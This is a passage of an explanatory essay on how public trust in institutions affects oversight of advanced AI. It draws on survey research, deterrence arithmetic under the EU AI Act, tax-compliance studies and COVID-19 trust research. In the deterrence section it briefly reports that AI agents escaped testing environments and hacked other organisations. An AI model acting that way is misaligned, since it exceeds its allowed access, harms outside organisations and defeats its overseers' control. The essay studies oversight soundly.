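# How public trust in institutions affects a society's ability to oversee advanced AI

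## What institutional trust is and what overseeing AI requires

Institutional trust is a person's willingness to rely on a public institution, such as a court, a ministry or a regulator, without being able to check or control what it does. Political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly through opinion surveys, largely because they expect trusted governments to pass reforms and win compliance more easily. The same expectation applies to overseeing artificial intelligence, because a government needs voters to back the effort, companies to hand over information, and sometimes people to follow instructions that inspectors could not enforce in every case.

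"Advanced AI" here means the most capable general-purpose models and the software agents that companies build on them. These agents can write programs, do research and act on computer networks with little human supervision. Legislatures write the rules for advanced AI, regulators and government testing institutes examine the systems, and courts settle disputes. Outside auditors and the developers' own safety teams do some of the checking.

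### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Much of the research on trust starts from the political theorist Russell Hardin, who described trust as a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X." *What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure* recounts that Hardin thought the idea of "generalized trust", a disposition to trust other people in general, was fundamentally flawed, because one person typically trusts another to do certain kinds of things. In a 2018 review of research on political trust, Citrin and Stoker apply the formula to politics, where B can be an institution as well as a person, and A's trust rests on a judgement that B will act with integrity and competence and will put A's interests first.

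People may trust an AI regulator to do some things but not others. A voter might trust it to test a model competently but doubt that the regulator would stand up to the company that made the model. An engineer at that company might trust the regulator to keep a confidential report secret, but not to understand it. A single question about "trust in the regulator" would not distinguish these judgements.

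Hardin's central point in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust* is that a rational person can only decide whom to trust from what they know at the time, and that early experience may shape the capacity to trust for a long time afterwards. Few people will ever deal with an AI regulator directly, so most will probably judge it, at least at first, by what they know of government in general.

People need trust only where they lack proof. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge hosts online, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that every guarantee is incomplete, and that even elaborate measures to keep people honest must rest on trust at some point. On this view, inspecting AI companies reduces the public's need to trust the developers, but the public must then trust the overseer.

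An overseeing institution is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable, whatever people believe about it. People can therefore trust an institution that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does. O'Neill's *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit* gives an example of each: investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was more dangerous than the disease. A campaign to raise trust in general would have helped only the parents.

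O'Neill concludes in a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." The aim should be to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else. Warranted trust is trust that matches an institution's trustworthiness, and AI oversight needs this kind. If the public trusts a regulator that lacks the staff to understand the models it approves, that trust does harm because it removes the pressure to fix the problem.

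Warranted trust is hard to achieve, though. O'Neill points out that untrustworthy people and organisations have to hide the fact, since a deception fails if everyone can detect it. Outsiders also cannot follow specialist work well enough to judge it directly. They rely on second-hand evidence such as audits, professional qualifications and declared conflicts of interest, which is useful only if they can understand it. AI makes this harder, because even a complete and honest technical report on a model's behaviour would do little to help most voters judge whether its regulator had done a good job.

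Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a decision and ought to be obeyed. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, the political scientist Margaret Levi (2019) distinguishes it from trustworthiness. She describes a trustworthy government as one that keeps its promises, decides and enforces fairly, and delivers goods and services, and a legitimate government as one that can appeal to widely accepted justifications for how it was chosen and what it does. Levi argues that trustworthiness is at best necessary for legitimacy and never sufficient. Her examples are the United States under President Trump and Britain after the Brexit vote, where governments were still largely trustworthy by objective standards but many citizens questioned their right to rule as they did.

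Levi also reports three conditions that the political theorist David Beetham set for legitimate power. It must conform to established rules, those rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and there must be some evidence that the ruled consent. Suppose a government and a handful of AI companies agree in private on a testing scheme. Even if the tests were excellent, the scheme could fail the second and third conditions, because nobody else accepted the arrangement or had the chance to. Levi lists the development of AI among the areas where societies face new choices about what they consider fair, which suggests that they have not yet settled on shared justifications for overseeing it.

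Satisfaction and interpersonal trust are easier to tell apart from institutional trust. Satisfaction is a person's judgment of a service they have already received. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, reported in June that 68% of recent users across its member countries are satisfied with administrative services such as applying for a passport, but only 40% of people trust their national government (OECD, 2026). Interpersonal trust is the belief that most other people can be trusted. It may make a person more willing to trust institutions, but the strength of this link varies, and researchers measure the two separately.

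### The tasks of oversight

Oversight capacity is the ability to carry out six tasks, and trust affects each one differently. An overseer must first get a mandate, meaning legal powers and a budget. It must then obtain information about AI systems, much of which only the developers hold, and judge what that information shows. It must also enforce its rules, act quickly in an emergency, and correct its own mistakes.

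| Task | What it involves | Whose trust it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Winning powers and money from a legislature | Voters |
| Information | Learning what models can do and what has gone wrong | Companies and their staff |
| Judgement | Deciding whether a system is safe enough | Voters and AI users, who must accept the finding |
| Enforcement | Getting companies and users to follow rules that inspectors cannot check everywhere | Companies and their staff; AI users |
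| Emergency action | Halting or withdrawing a system at short notice | Companies and their staff; AI users |
| Correction | Finding and reversing the overseer's own errors | Companies and their staff, who report errors; voters, who judge the response |

The requirements in the table depend on trust to different degrees. Judgement depends mainly on expertise and access, so a regulator with good engineers can reach the right answer about a model even if most of the country distrusts the regulator. Distrust becomes a problem when the regulator has to persuade anyone to act on that answer. Information depends heavily on the trust of a few thousand people inside a few companies, whose opinion of the regulator may have little to do with public opinion. Legal powers can partly substitute for trust, since a company that fears a large fine may hand over its records even if it distrusts the regulator.

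AI users' trust in a product is different from their trust in the institutions that oversee it. A person who trusts a chatbot to give good medical advice trusts a product, and perhaps the company behind it. That is weak evidence of whether the same person would trust a regulator who ordered the chatbot offline. Strong trust in the product could even make the order harder to accept.

### How surveys measure trust

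Nearly all the figures on institutional trust come from direct survey questions. Respondents to the OECD's Trust Survey answer the question "how much do you trust the national government?" on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) counts answers from 0 to 4 as low or no trust, 5 as neutral, and 6 to 10 as high or moderately high trust, so someone who picks 6 is grouped with someone who picks 10.

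In most countries, a polling firm collected the answers online and filled quotas so that the sample resembled the adult population. This is cheaper than drawing people at random, but it misses those who never join online panels, and they may trust government more or less than everyone else. The OECD average gives each country equal weight, so Iceland counts for as much as Japan. The 40% is therefore the level in a typical member country rather than the share of all people living in member countries.

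The World Values Survey measures interpersonal and institutional trust with separate questions. The first asks whether most people can be trusted or whether one needs to be very careful in dealing with people. The second asks how much confidence the respondent has in each institution on a list, with four possible answers from "a great deal" to "none at all". The European Union's Eurobarometer offers only two main answers, "tend to trust" and "tend not to trust". Percentages from the two surveys therefore cannot be compared directly, although each survey is useful for following one country over time.

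The more serious limitation is that the questions are too general. Researchers may define trust as "A trusts B to do X", but Devine and van der Meer (2026), in *Trust*, observe that surveys rarely specify X, so respondents decide for themselves what trust means. They also find that researchers have paid little attention to whether trust follows trustworthiness. Levi (2022), in *The Obligations of Government & the Responsibilities of the Governed*, worries that a general question about trust in government may pick up opinions of the politicians in office. If so, a change of president could move measured trust by several points without changing how people regard the technical agencies that would examine an AI model.

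The OECD's survey partly gets round this by also asking people how likely government is to behave well in particular situations. About 51% think that institutions would be ready to protect lives in a large-scale emergency. About 42% expect the government to use the best available evidence in its decisions, and the same share expect it to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately. Only 32% think it likely that the government would refuse a corporation's demand for a policy that helped its industry but could harm society. These questions measure expectations, which are close to trust but not identical to it. Still, they match the tasks of oversight fairly well, and the lowest result is for resistance to corporate pressure, which an AI regulator would need in all of those tasks.

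People in authoritarian states may be afraid to answer questions about trust honestly. Tannenberg (2017) tested for this in *The autocratic trust bias* using the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries that ends by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Many say the government, even though the interviewers introduce themselves as independent. In Guinea in 2013, 56% of those who suspected the government said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31% of those who didn't. In Ghana, a much more democratic country, the gap was only 4 percentage points.

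Tannenberg then checked the pattern with more than 140,000 respondents in 36 countries. Suspicion that the government was behind the survey inflated answers to political questions in the more autocratic countries but not in the more democratic ones. It made no difference to harmless questions, such as how much people trust their neighbours. The share of people with this suspicion ranged from 30% in Egypt to 75% in South Africa, but it was only weakly correlated with how democratic a country was (r = 0.11), so the distortion seems to come from fear of what a government might do with the answers. The method cannot show how large the total distortion is, because people who believe the interviewer is independent may also be censoring themselves.

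China is the important case for AI because it builds some of the most capable systems and surveys there regularly find very high trust in the central government. Researchers there have used list experiments, in which one group of people gets a list of harmless statements and a second group gets the same list plus one sensitive statement. Everyone says only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has to reveal an individual opinion. In *Making the List* (2022), Nicholson and Huang used this method and found that people overstate their trust in the central government but that a majority still trusts it. The high trust reported in China is therefore probably partly real and partly due to caution, and a ranking that places China above democracies based on direct questions is unreliable.

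### Current levels

The latest OECD survey took place mostly between September and November 2025, in 33 member countries. On average 40% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government and 43% had low or none, while 15% gave the neutral answer. Other institutions did better:

| Institution | High or moderately high trust, OECD average |
|---|---|
| Armed forces | 66% |
| Police | 63% |
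| Courts and judicial system | 54% |
| Local government | 46% |
| National civil service | 45% |
| National government | 40% |

This ranking is fairly typical of democracies. People tend to trust bodies that keep order and apply the law more than those where politicians argue, and the OECD regards this as a possible sign of healthy scepticism. An AI regulator's rank would depend on whether people see it as part of the civil service, something closer to a court, or an arm of the government of the day.

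Trust in institutions varies widely between countries. In Denmark, 77% of people trust the courts, compared with 24% in Chile. Across the 29 countries that took part in both 2023 and 2025, the share of people who trust the national government barely changed, going from 40.0% to 40.7%. Trust can change much faster in a single country. In Japan, the share rose by 22 percentage points between 2021 and 2025.

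The United States did not take part. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that works to improve the federal government, asked Americans the same question in the spring of 2026 and found that 27% trusted the federal government, down from 33% in 2025 and 40% in 2022. The 2026 figure would place the country 31st of 39, level with Latvia and just ahead of Chile, according to the Partnership's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*. Switzerland ranked first at 62%. The American rank is approximate because the survey came several months after most of the others.

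## Why people and companies follow rules they could evade

Inspectors see only a fraction of what people and companies do, so an AI rule works only if most of those it covers follow it when nobody is checking. Researchers have two main explanations for why they would: they fear punishment, or they believe that the authority deserves their cooperation. Trust matters mostly to voluntary compliance, which means following a rule for reasons other than fear of detection and punishment. Regulators need this kind of compliance most where punishment is unlikely.

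### The arithmetic of deterrence

The first explanation is that self-interested people and companies weigh the gain from breaking a rule (g) against the expected penalty. In the simplest version, the expected penalty is the probability of detection (p) times the size of the penalty (F), and they comply only if p × F is greater than g, which means the probability of detection must be above g / F. The economist Gary Becker formalised this explanation in 1968, and Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied it to tax evasion in 1972.

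The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, provides a real value for F. It allows the European Commission, the EU's executive, to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore faces a fine of at most €300 million. If a breach would earn or save the company €60 million, the fine deters it only if the probability of detection is above 60/300, or 20%. The fine alone could not deter a breach worth more than €300 million, even if punishment were certain.

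The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. It can be harsh, since a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could lose 30% of a year's revenue.

The 20% threshold also depends on what else the large company expects to lose. The fine may well be below the maximum, because the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach and keep the fine proportionate. But the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when these powers took effect in August. The table shows how the threshold changes for the same €60 million breach.

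| What the company expects to lose | Total loss | Probability needed to deter the breach |
|---|---|---|
| A fine at half the maximum | €150 million | 40% |
| The maximum fine | €300 million | 20% |
| The maximum fine and the €60 million gain | €360 million | 17% |
| The maximum fine and €900 million of profit from European sales | €1.2 billion | 5% |

The €900 million figure is invented, but a large developer could easily have more to fear from losing European customers than from the fine.

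After detecting a breach, the Commission must still show that the Act covers what the company did and that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. If the Commission detected half of all breaches but only a third of those cases ended in a fine, a breach would have about a 17% chance of leading to a fine. At those odds, even the maximum fine would not deter the breach in the example.

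The Commission's first test of these powers raises this problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The companies disclosed the incidents, but the Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. By 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission had only sent requests for information, although formal investigations could open that month or in January. If the exemption covers such incidents, companies can expect no fine for the next one, even if the Commission hears about it immediately.

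A company could also hide evidence to make detection less likely, so the Act applies the same maximum fine to a company that gives misleading information or refuses the Commission access to a model.

Research on crime suggests that penalties deter people less than their likelihood and size would imply. Tyler (2024) concludes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that deterrence works but that its effects are usually weak. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained only about 5% of the variation in drug use. The perceived likelihood of punishment matters most, then its speed, then its severity. For example, publicity for a crackdown on drunk driving reduced offences at first, but they returned to their old level once drivers realised that the risk of detection was still low.

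Companies may be easier to deter than the average offender. Tyler reports that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary but not for crimes people commit in the heat of the moment, and a company's decision to skip a safety test is more like burglary. Tyler also cites an estimate that a risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. If that were true of AI companies, the 20% in the example would not be enough to deter them. But a company with lawyers and risk analysts probably gives more weight to a 20% chance of losing €300 million than a shoplifter gives to a 20% chance of arrest.

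### Fair treatment and the behaviour of others

Tyler argues that people comply with an authority they see as legitimate because they feel a duty to obey it, whether or not anyone is watching. In this account, legitimacy comes mainly from procedural justice, meaning how fairly the authority makes and applies its decisions, and much less from whether people like the outcome. A fair authority hears people's side, applies its rules consistently, explains its decisions and treats people with respect. People must also believe that it cares about their needs.

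The AI Act already requires some of this. Before the Commission fines a company, it must share its preliminary findings and let the company reply.

Tyler first developed the argument from interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984, about half of whom answered questions again a year later. In *The role of procedural justice and legitimacy in shaping public support* (2003), Sunshine and Tyler used two surveys of New Yorkers to compare fair procedures with the risk of punishment, the police's success against crime and the fair distribution of police services. They found that legitimacy strongly influenced how people responded to the police.

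Surveys like these may show only that law-abiding people think better of the police. A meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 64 studies, partly addresses this problem. People who regarded an authority as legitimate were more likely to comply with the law, and the link also appeared in studies that followed the same people over time. The direct link between fair procedures and compliance was weak, and it disappeared in those longer studies. Fair procedures therefore seem to help mainly by persuading people that the authority is legitimate. An AI regulator that held hearings but ignored the testimony would probably gain little compliance.

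Threats of punishment may also undermine this sense of duty. Tyler describes research in psychology and economics which suggests that sanctions weaken people's own reasons for behaving well. One of the best-known papers is titled "A Fine Is a Price", and an AI company might come to see a €300 million fine as the price of launching a product early. But punishment and legitimacy don't always conflict. In a recent study, police officers trained in procedural justice patrolled high-crime areas intensively, and crime fell while police legitimacy rose.

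In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), a study of two centuries of military service policy in six democracies, Levi argues that citizens are more likely to comply if they think that the government makes and carries out its policies fairly, and that other citizens are doing their share. Military service is hard to explain by self-interest, because no benefit from winning a war could make up for dying in it.

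No ruler can force everyone to pay taxes, Levi explains in the Berggruen Institute's *Reports of U.S. Democracy's Death Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, because "they can't have a fed under every bed." Rulers need what Levi calls quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people feel some obligation to pay but do so only if certain conditions are met, such as the government being reliable.

Levi studied citizens, but the condition that others also comply may matter even more for AI companies, because they compete with each other. Suppose that a mandatory safety test delays each new model by two months. A developer that expects its rivals to run the test loses little by running it too. But if it suspects that a rival is cheating, it could lose customers by complying and might stop, even if it considers the regulator fair. To keep companies complying, the regulator has to show them that it catches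 those that cheat.

### Power and trust in tax research

*Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) proposes that compliance depends on both the power of the tax authorities and trust in them. Power here means how well taxpayers think the authorities can detect and punish evasion. Trust means the general opinion that the authorities are benevolent and work for the common good. In this theory, most people evade what they can when both are low. More power produces enforced compliance and more trust produces voluntary compliance, but each further increase in either has a smaller effect than the last.

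Power and trust can partly replace each other in this framework, so an increase in either matters most when the other is low. People who trusted the authority completely would pay without being forced, and an all-powerful authority could collect the money even from people who hated it.

In their "slippery slope" framework, Kirchler and colleagues argue that high compliance is stable only at the extremes of power or trust, which no real authority can reach, and that it tends to decline everywhere else. A taxpayer who has lost trust in the authorities sees a routine audit as an accusation and feels justified in hiding money. The authorities respond with a more thorough audit, which the taxpayer takes as proof of unfair treatment. The same could happen between an AI regulator and a developer, with the developer bringing in more lawyers and answering less candidly after each demand for documents.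 Trust can also grow, since honest taxpayers may trust the authorities more when they see cheats punished, but Kirchler and colleagues think trust is harder to gain than to lose.

The framework may also explain why earlier research on audits and fines was inconsistent. In one experiment that held the expected penalty constant, higher fines increased compliance and more frequent audits did not. Other experiments found the opposite, which is closer to Tyler's view that certainty matters more than severity. Kirchler and colleagues argue that the effect depends on how taxpayers interpret a penalty. They see a fine as fair punishment for harming the community if they trust the authorities, and as a move in a game of cops and robbers if they don't.

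Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues (2019), in *Trust and Power as Determinants of Tax Compliance across 44 Nations*, tested the framework on 14,509 students between 2011 and 2013. Each student read about a fictional country called Varosia, which had the same size and population as the student's own country, and imagined paying taxes there as a self-employed business owner. The researchers randomly gave each student one of four descriptions. Varosia's authorities had either high or low trust, and either high or low power to fight tax evasion. The students then answered questions on nine-point scales, with these results:

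| Outcome | Effect of high trust when power is low | Effect of high trust when power is high | Effect of high power when trust is low | Effect of high power when trust is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to pay honestly | +1.43 | +1.06 | +1.64 | +1.28 |
| Voluntary compliance | +0.85 | +1.33 | −0.26 | +0.22 |
| Enforced compliance | +0.07 | −0.15 | +2.63 | +2.41 |
| Intention to evade | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.27 | −0.42 |

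All of these effects are statistically significant except the +0.07. High trust increased the intention to pay honestly in all 44 countries, and high power did so everywhere except Pakistan. Together they increased it by less than the sum of their separate effects. This fits the original idea that power and trust partly replace each other, although Batrancea and colleagues had expected power to work better when trust was high.

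The results for voluntary compliance are more worrying for a distrusted regulator. When trust was low, high power made the students feel less morally obliged to pay. This effect was significant in 13 countries and absent in the other 31. When trust was high, power made them feel slightly more obliged. A government that gives an unpopular AI regulator large new powers might therefore get more compliance overall, but only for as long as the inspections continued.

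The questions on evasion were the most concrete. One asked the students whether they would leave a cash payment off their tax return. Trust had about twice as much effect on evasion as power did, when each was measured with the other low. But even with age and gender included, the statistical model explained only 6% of the variation in evasion between students, compared with 21% for the general intention to pay honestly. Real decisions about evasion are even more concrete and involve real money.

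Most of the students had probably paid little tax, so their answers may be a poor guide to what business owners do. In the high-trust version, citizens trusted the authorities, but the authorities were also transparent and gave free advice, so the students may have been responding to this good conduct rather than to trust. The experiment is therefore better evidence that regulators should behave well than that they should try to improve their image.

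### How much difference trust makes

Outside the laboratory, the effects of trust look modest. A meta-analysis of the consequences of political trust covers 329 estimates from 61 papers dated 1995 to 2022, with more than 3.6 million observations. It reports correlation coefficients, which run from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. The average correlation across all outcomes, ignoring direction, was about 0.08. Trusting people were slightly more likely to vote (0.06) and to support environmental policies (0.09), and trust had almost no relationship with protest. The correlation was higher, at 0.13 (margin of error 0.03 to 0.23), for behaviour and attitudes in the COVID-19 pandemic, a category that included most of the evidence on compliance.

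Suppose that 500 people have high trust and 500 have low trust, and that half of the 1,000 comply with some rule. If trust and compliance were unrelated, 250 people in each group would comply. With a correlation of r = 0.10, about 275 people in the high-trust group (55%) would comply, compared with 225 in the low-trust group (45%). When both splits are even, the gap in percentage points is r times 100, so the average of 0.08 would mean 54% against 46%.

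So knowing whether someone trusts the government helps little in predicting whether that person will comply, but the effect across a whole society can still be worthwhile. If the relationship in the example were entirely causal, and the low-trust half began complying at the same rate as the high-trust half, overall compliance would rise from 50% to 55%.

The relationship may not be entirely causal, though. About 77% of the estimates came from surveys that measured trust and the outcome at the same time, so the outcome might have influenced trust, or something else might have influenced both. The average was nearly the same without those surveys (0.073) as in those surveys alone (0.077), which is somewhat reassuring. Nearly four-fifths of the data came from Europe and North America, which leaves much of the world uncovered.

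Fear of punishment has modest effects too. Perceived risk explained 5% of the variation in drug use, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. This is larger than the figures for trust, but it comes from a single study of a very different kind of behaviour. Tyler judges that legitimacy has more influence than fear of punishment in research that compares them directly.

### From taxpayers to AI companies

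AI rules apply to two very different groups. The first is AI users and small deployers, which are businesses such as clinics or recruitment agencies that use AI systems built by others. Like taxpayers, they are far too numerous to inspect, and each breach does limited harm. If a rule required a person to review every job application that an AI system rejects, it would depend on thousands of offices following it unobserved, and a five-point rise in compliance would matter. The closest evidence is *Testing the "slippery slope framework" among self-employed taxpayers* (Kogler, Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2015), a survey of 476 people running their own businesses. Those who thought the tax system had fair procedures and shared the burden fairly reported more voluntary compliance.

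The second group is the handful of large companies that develop the most capable models. An average compliance rate is of little use for a group this small. If nine developers follow a safety rule and the tenth releases a dangerous model, the rule has failed despite 90% compliance. Deterrence should also be more practical here than with taxpayers. Tyler finds that enforcement works best when authorities concentrate their resources, and a regulator could watch ten companies continuously. Detecting a breach is technically difficult, however, because engineers may have skipped a test or left a result out of a report, and even an inspector in the building could miss it.

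There is much less direct evidence on how trust affects compliance by large companies than by individuals. *Cooperative tax compliance* (Kirchler, Kogler and Muehlbacher, 2014) reports that several European tax authorities have adopted cooperative schemes under names such as "horizontal monitoring". In a typical scheme, a company tells the authority early about doubtful tax positions and receives quicker answers and lighter audits in return. The spread of these schemes shows that officials believe in cooperation, but it is weak evidence that cooperation works, because the companies that volunteer may be the ones with the least to hide.

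A field experiment on American taxpayers suggests that relying on threats alone is risky. Researchers told some taxpayers that their next returns would receive "close examination". Those with low and middle incomes then complied more, but those with high incomes complied less. One plausible reason is that wealthy people have advisers who treat an audit as the start of a negotiation. AI companies have even better advisers, so they might respond to threats in the same way.

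Companies also act through their employees, whose motives can differ from the company's. Tyler found that both rewards and sanctions affected whether employees followed workplace rules, so compliance with a developer's safety rules may depend on whom it promotes as well as whom it disciplines. Employees can also report their employer. Kirchler and colleagues use whistleblowing on corporate tax evasion as an example of how trust increases an authority's power. The same would apply to AI, although what staff actually tell regulators is a separate question. In the earlier example, a €300 million fine with a 15% chance of detection would not deter the €60 million breach. The same fine would deter it if the chance rose to 25% because enough engineers trusted the regulator to act on their reports and protect their names.

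## What the COVID-19 pandemic showed about trust in a crisis

Tax authorities have years to win people's cooperation and can correct this year's mistakes next year. In an emergency, a government may have only days, and it must ask for sacrifices before anyone knows whether they will work. COVID-19 is the best-studied emergency of this kind. From early 2020, most governments asked people to stay at home, keep their distance and later accept new vaccines, and researchers could compare how people responded across most of the world. An AI emergency might also depend on many people changing their behaviour at once, or only on a few engineers at one company.

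### Comparing 177 countries

Some countries had far more infections than others, and the gaps did not match differences in wealth or medical resources. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) looked for the reasons in data on 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021.

They started from estimates of how many people had caught the virus, because official case counts depend on how much a country tests. The estimates combined reported cases, hospital figures and deaths, corrected for deaths that countries had missed. They came to 433 infections per 1,000 people worldwide, 1 in China and 988 in Afghanistan.

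The researchers then adjusted for factors that governments could do little about. For infections, these were the pneumonia season, population density, income, the share of people living below 100 metres, and possible earlier exposure to related viruses from bats. The researchers estimated how infections varied with each factor, then calculated a standardised infection rate, which is the rate each country would have had if it had matched the world average on all five. They similarly adjusted the share of infected people who died, where age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries.

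They then compared the standardised rates with 12 measures of pandemic preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions, one at a time. With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance, so they lowered the threshold for statistical significance from the usual 0.05 to 0.0018.

Countries with more trust in government, more interpersonal trust or less corruption had fewer infections. None of the preparedness measures had a meaningful link to infections, and neither did democracy, government effectiveness or trust in science. Trust had no clear link to the share of infected people who died. That makes sense if trust affects how people behave before they fall ill more than it affects how well hospitals treat them.

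Trust in government explained 7.4% of the differences in infection rates and interpersonal trust explained 16.5%, while about 61% remained unexplained. These shares correspond to correlations of roughly 0.27 and 0.41, much higher than researchers usually find between individuals' trust and their behaviour. Correlations are often higher when researchers compare country averages, because averages hide most of the variation between individuals.

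Bollyky and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which they place at about the 75th percentile. They raised each country below that level to Denmark's level in their statistical model and predicted its new infection rate. If the associations were causal, the results would be:

| Change | Fewer infections worldwide | Uncertainty interval | Infections per 1,000 people |
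|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 433 |
| Trust in government at least at Denmark's level | 12.9% | 5.7% to 17.8% | about 377 |
| Interpersonal trust at least at Denmark's level | 40.3% | 24.3% to 51.4% | about 258 |

Adding the two percentages would be a mistake, because the model treated the two kinds of trust as unrelated. The larger percentage is for interpersonal trust, which no regulator controls. It fits Levi's argument that people comply more readily if they think others are doing their share, since staying at home achieves little if the neighbours keep gathering.

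### Whether trust was the cause

IHME's *Lack of trust has helped fuel the COVID-19 pandemic, new study shows* (2022), a press release from the University of Washington institute that led the research, gave both percentages but left out the condition "if causal".

Trusting countries differ from others in many ways. For example, they tend to have less corruption, which was also linked to fewer infections. An honest health ministry is more likely to buy tests that work, and people are also more likely to trust it. The researchers tested each factor separately, so their figures for trust include any effect of the factors that usually accompany it.

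Success against the virus may also have produced some of the trust. The trust surveys ran from 2017 to 2021, so some respondents had already seen how their government was coping. The researchers had to estimate trust scores for countries with missing survey data.

It is also unclear how trust would have reduced infections. In richer countries, more trust went with higher vaccination rates, but trust was already linked to infections in the first ten months, before vaccines were widely available. The researchers found larger reductions in movement only in less corrupt countries and reported no such link for either kind of trust, so their results don't show that the early link arose because trusting people stayed at home more.

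Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge that identifying causes would take more data and a different kind of study. Even if the figures were entirely causal, they would apply to a world in which most countries had Danish levels of trust before the pandemic began, and a government could not learn from them how to reach those levels.

### Why preparedness scores predicted so little

The best-known preparedness score is the Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. According to IHME, the United States and France ranked higher on preparedness than the Philippines and the Dominican Republic but had much worse outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues argue that such scores miss the effects of poor leadership and political dysfunction. Their designers also meant the scores to reveal gaps in a country's defences, not to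 predict which countries would do best.

Later research suggests that the scores may have predicted more than this. Well-prepared countries are better at counting their sick, which can make their outcomes look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that a 10% higher index score was associated with a 15% higher rate of recording infections. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that, among the larger European Union countries and Britain, better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic (r = 0.52) but lower ones by July 2021 (r = −0.55).

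*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) challenged the *Lancet* result most directly. The study divided each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, by the deaths it would have had if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. Better-prepared countries had slightly more deaths before this correction for age (r = 0.11) and clearly fewer after it (r = −0.39). Under-reporting cannot fully explain the difference from the *Lancet* result, because Bollyky and colleagues had also corrected for it. The finding is fragile, since it did not hold with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*.

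In the same data, public confidence in government had a correlation of −0.37 with deaths, about as strong as that of the entire preparedness index. Government effectiveness had a stronger correlation, at −0.60. The countries that did well may therefore have had trustworthy institutions, and their people's trust may partly have reflected this.

A more recent paper, *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19* (Brown, Dattilo and Rockey, 2025), points the same way. The researchers tested a huge number of combinations of dozens of proposed explanations, and identified the explanations that kept appearing in the combinations that fit the data best. The rule of law and control of corruption reliably predicted fewer excess deaths in 2020, even after the researchers accounted for each government's policies. They did not include any measure of trust, so their results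 cannot rule out a separate effect of trust. But as with the tax experiment, the evidence favours making institutions better over making them look better.

### What individuals did

Comparisons between countries cannot show whether the people who trusted their government were the ones who followed its rules. Surveys of individuals can. Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues (2023), in *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic*, combined 426 estimates from 67 studies, covering almost 1.5 million observations:

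| Outcome | Correlation with political trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with health measures | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Vaccination, including willingness | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.12 |
| Seeing the virus as risky or serious | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.12 |

By the earlier rule of thumb, the figure for compliance means a gap of about 11 percentage points between high-trust and low-trust people. Trust was most strongly linked to belief in conspiracy theories, but cause and effect are particularly hard to separate there, because someone who believes that the government invented the pandemic is unlikely to trust it.

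The results also depended on whom people trusted. Trust in health authorities correlated with vaccination at 0.18 but with compliance at only 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Trust in government correlated more strongly with compliance (0.12) than with vaccination (0.07). Devine and colleagues therefore suggest that health authorities should lead on vaccination messages and governments on rules. The advice is sensible, but the data cannot confirm that it works, since people who already favour vaccines may trust health authorities for that reason.

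Trust in President Trump is the clearest case of trust being associated with worse outcomes. People who trusted him were less likely to comply or get vaccinated and more likely to believe conspiracy theories, while trust in other American institutions generally had the opposite relationship. Devine and colleagues explain this by describing trust as a shortcut. Most people can't judge the evidence on a new virus themselves, so they follow the advice of someone they trust, and the outcome depends on how good that advice is.

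The correlation between trust and compliance also differed widely by region. It was 0.34 in North America and 0.15 in Europe, and studies elsewhere found no clear link. Devine and colleagues could not explain the gap, and they found no usable studies from Africa. Almost all the studies relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, and people who trust the government may also be more inclined to say they obeyed it.

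*Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis* (2026), a larger and more recent review, covers 151 studies from 62 countries. In 63 of them (42%), the link between trust and compliance was negative, mixed or not statistically significant. This is consistent with an average correlation of about 0.1. Even if the true correlation were 0.10 everywhere, many studies would miss it, because a survey of 400 people would detect it only about half the time. The review also found that the result depended on the behaviour in question and on whether the law required it.

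### Movement in European regions

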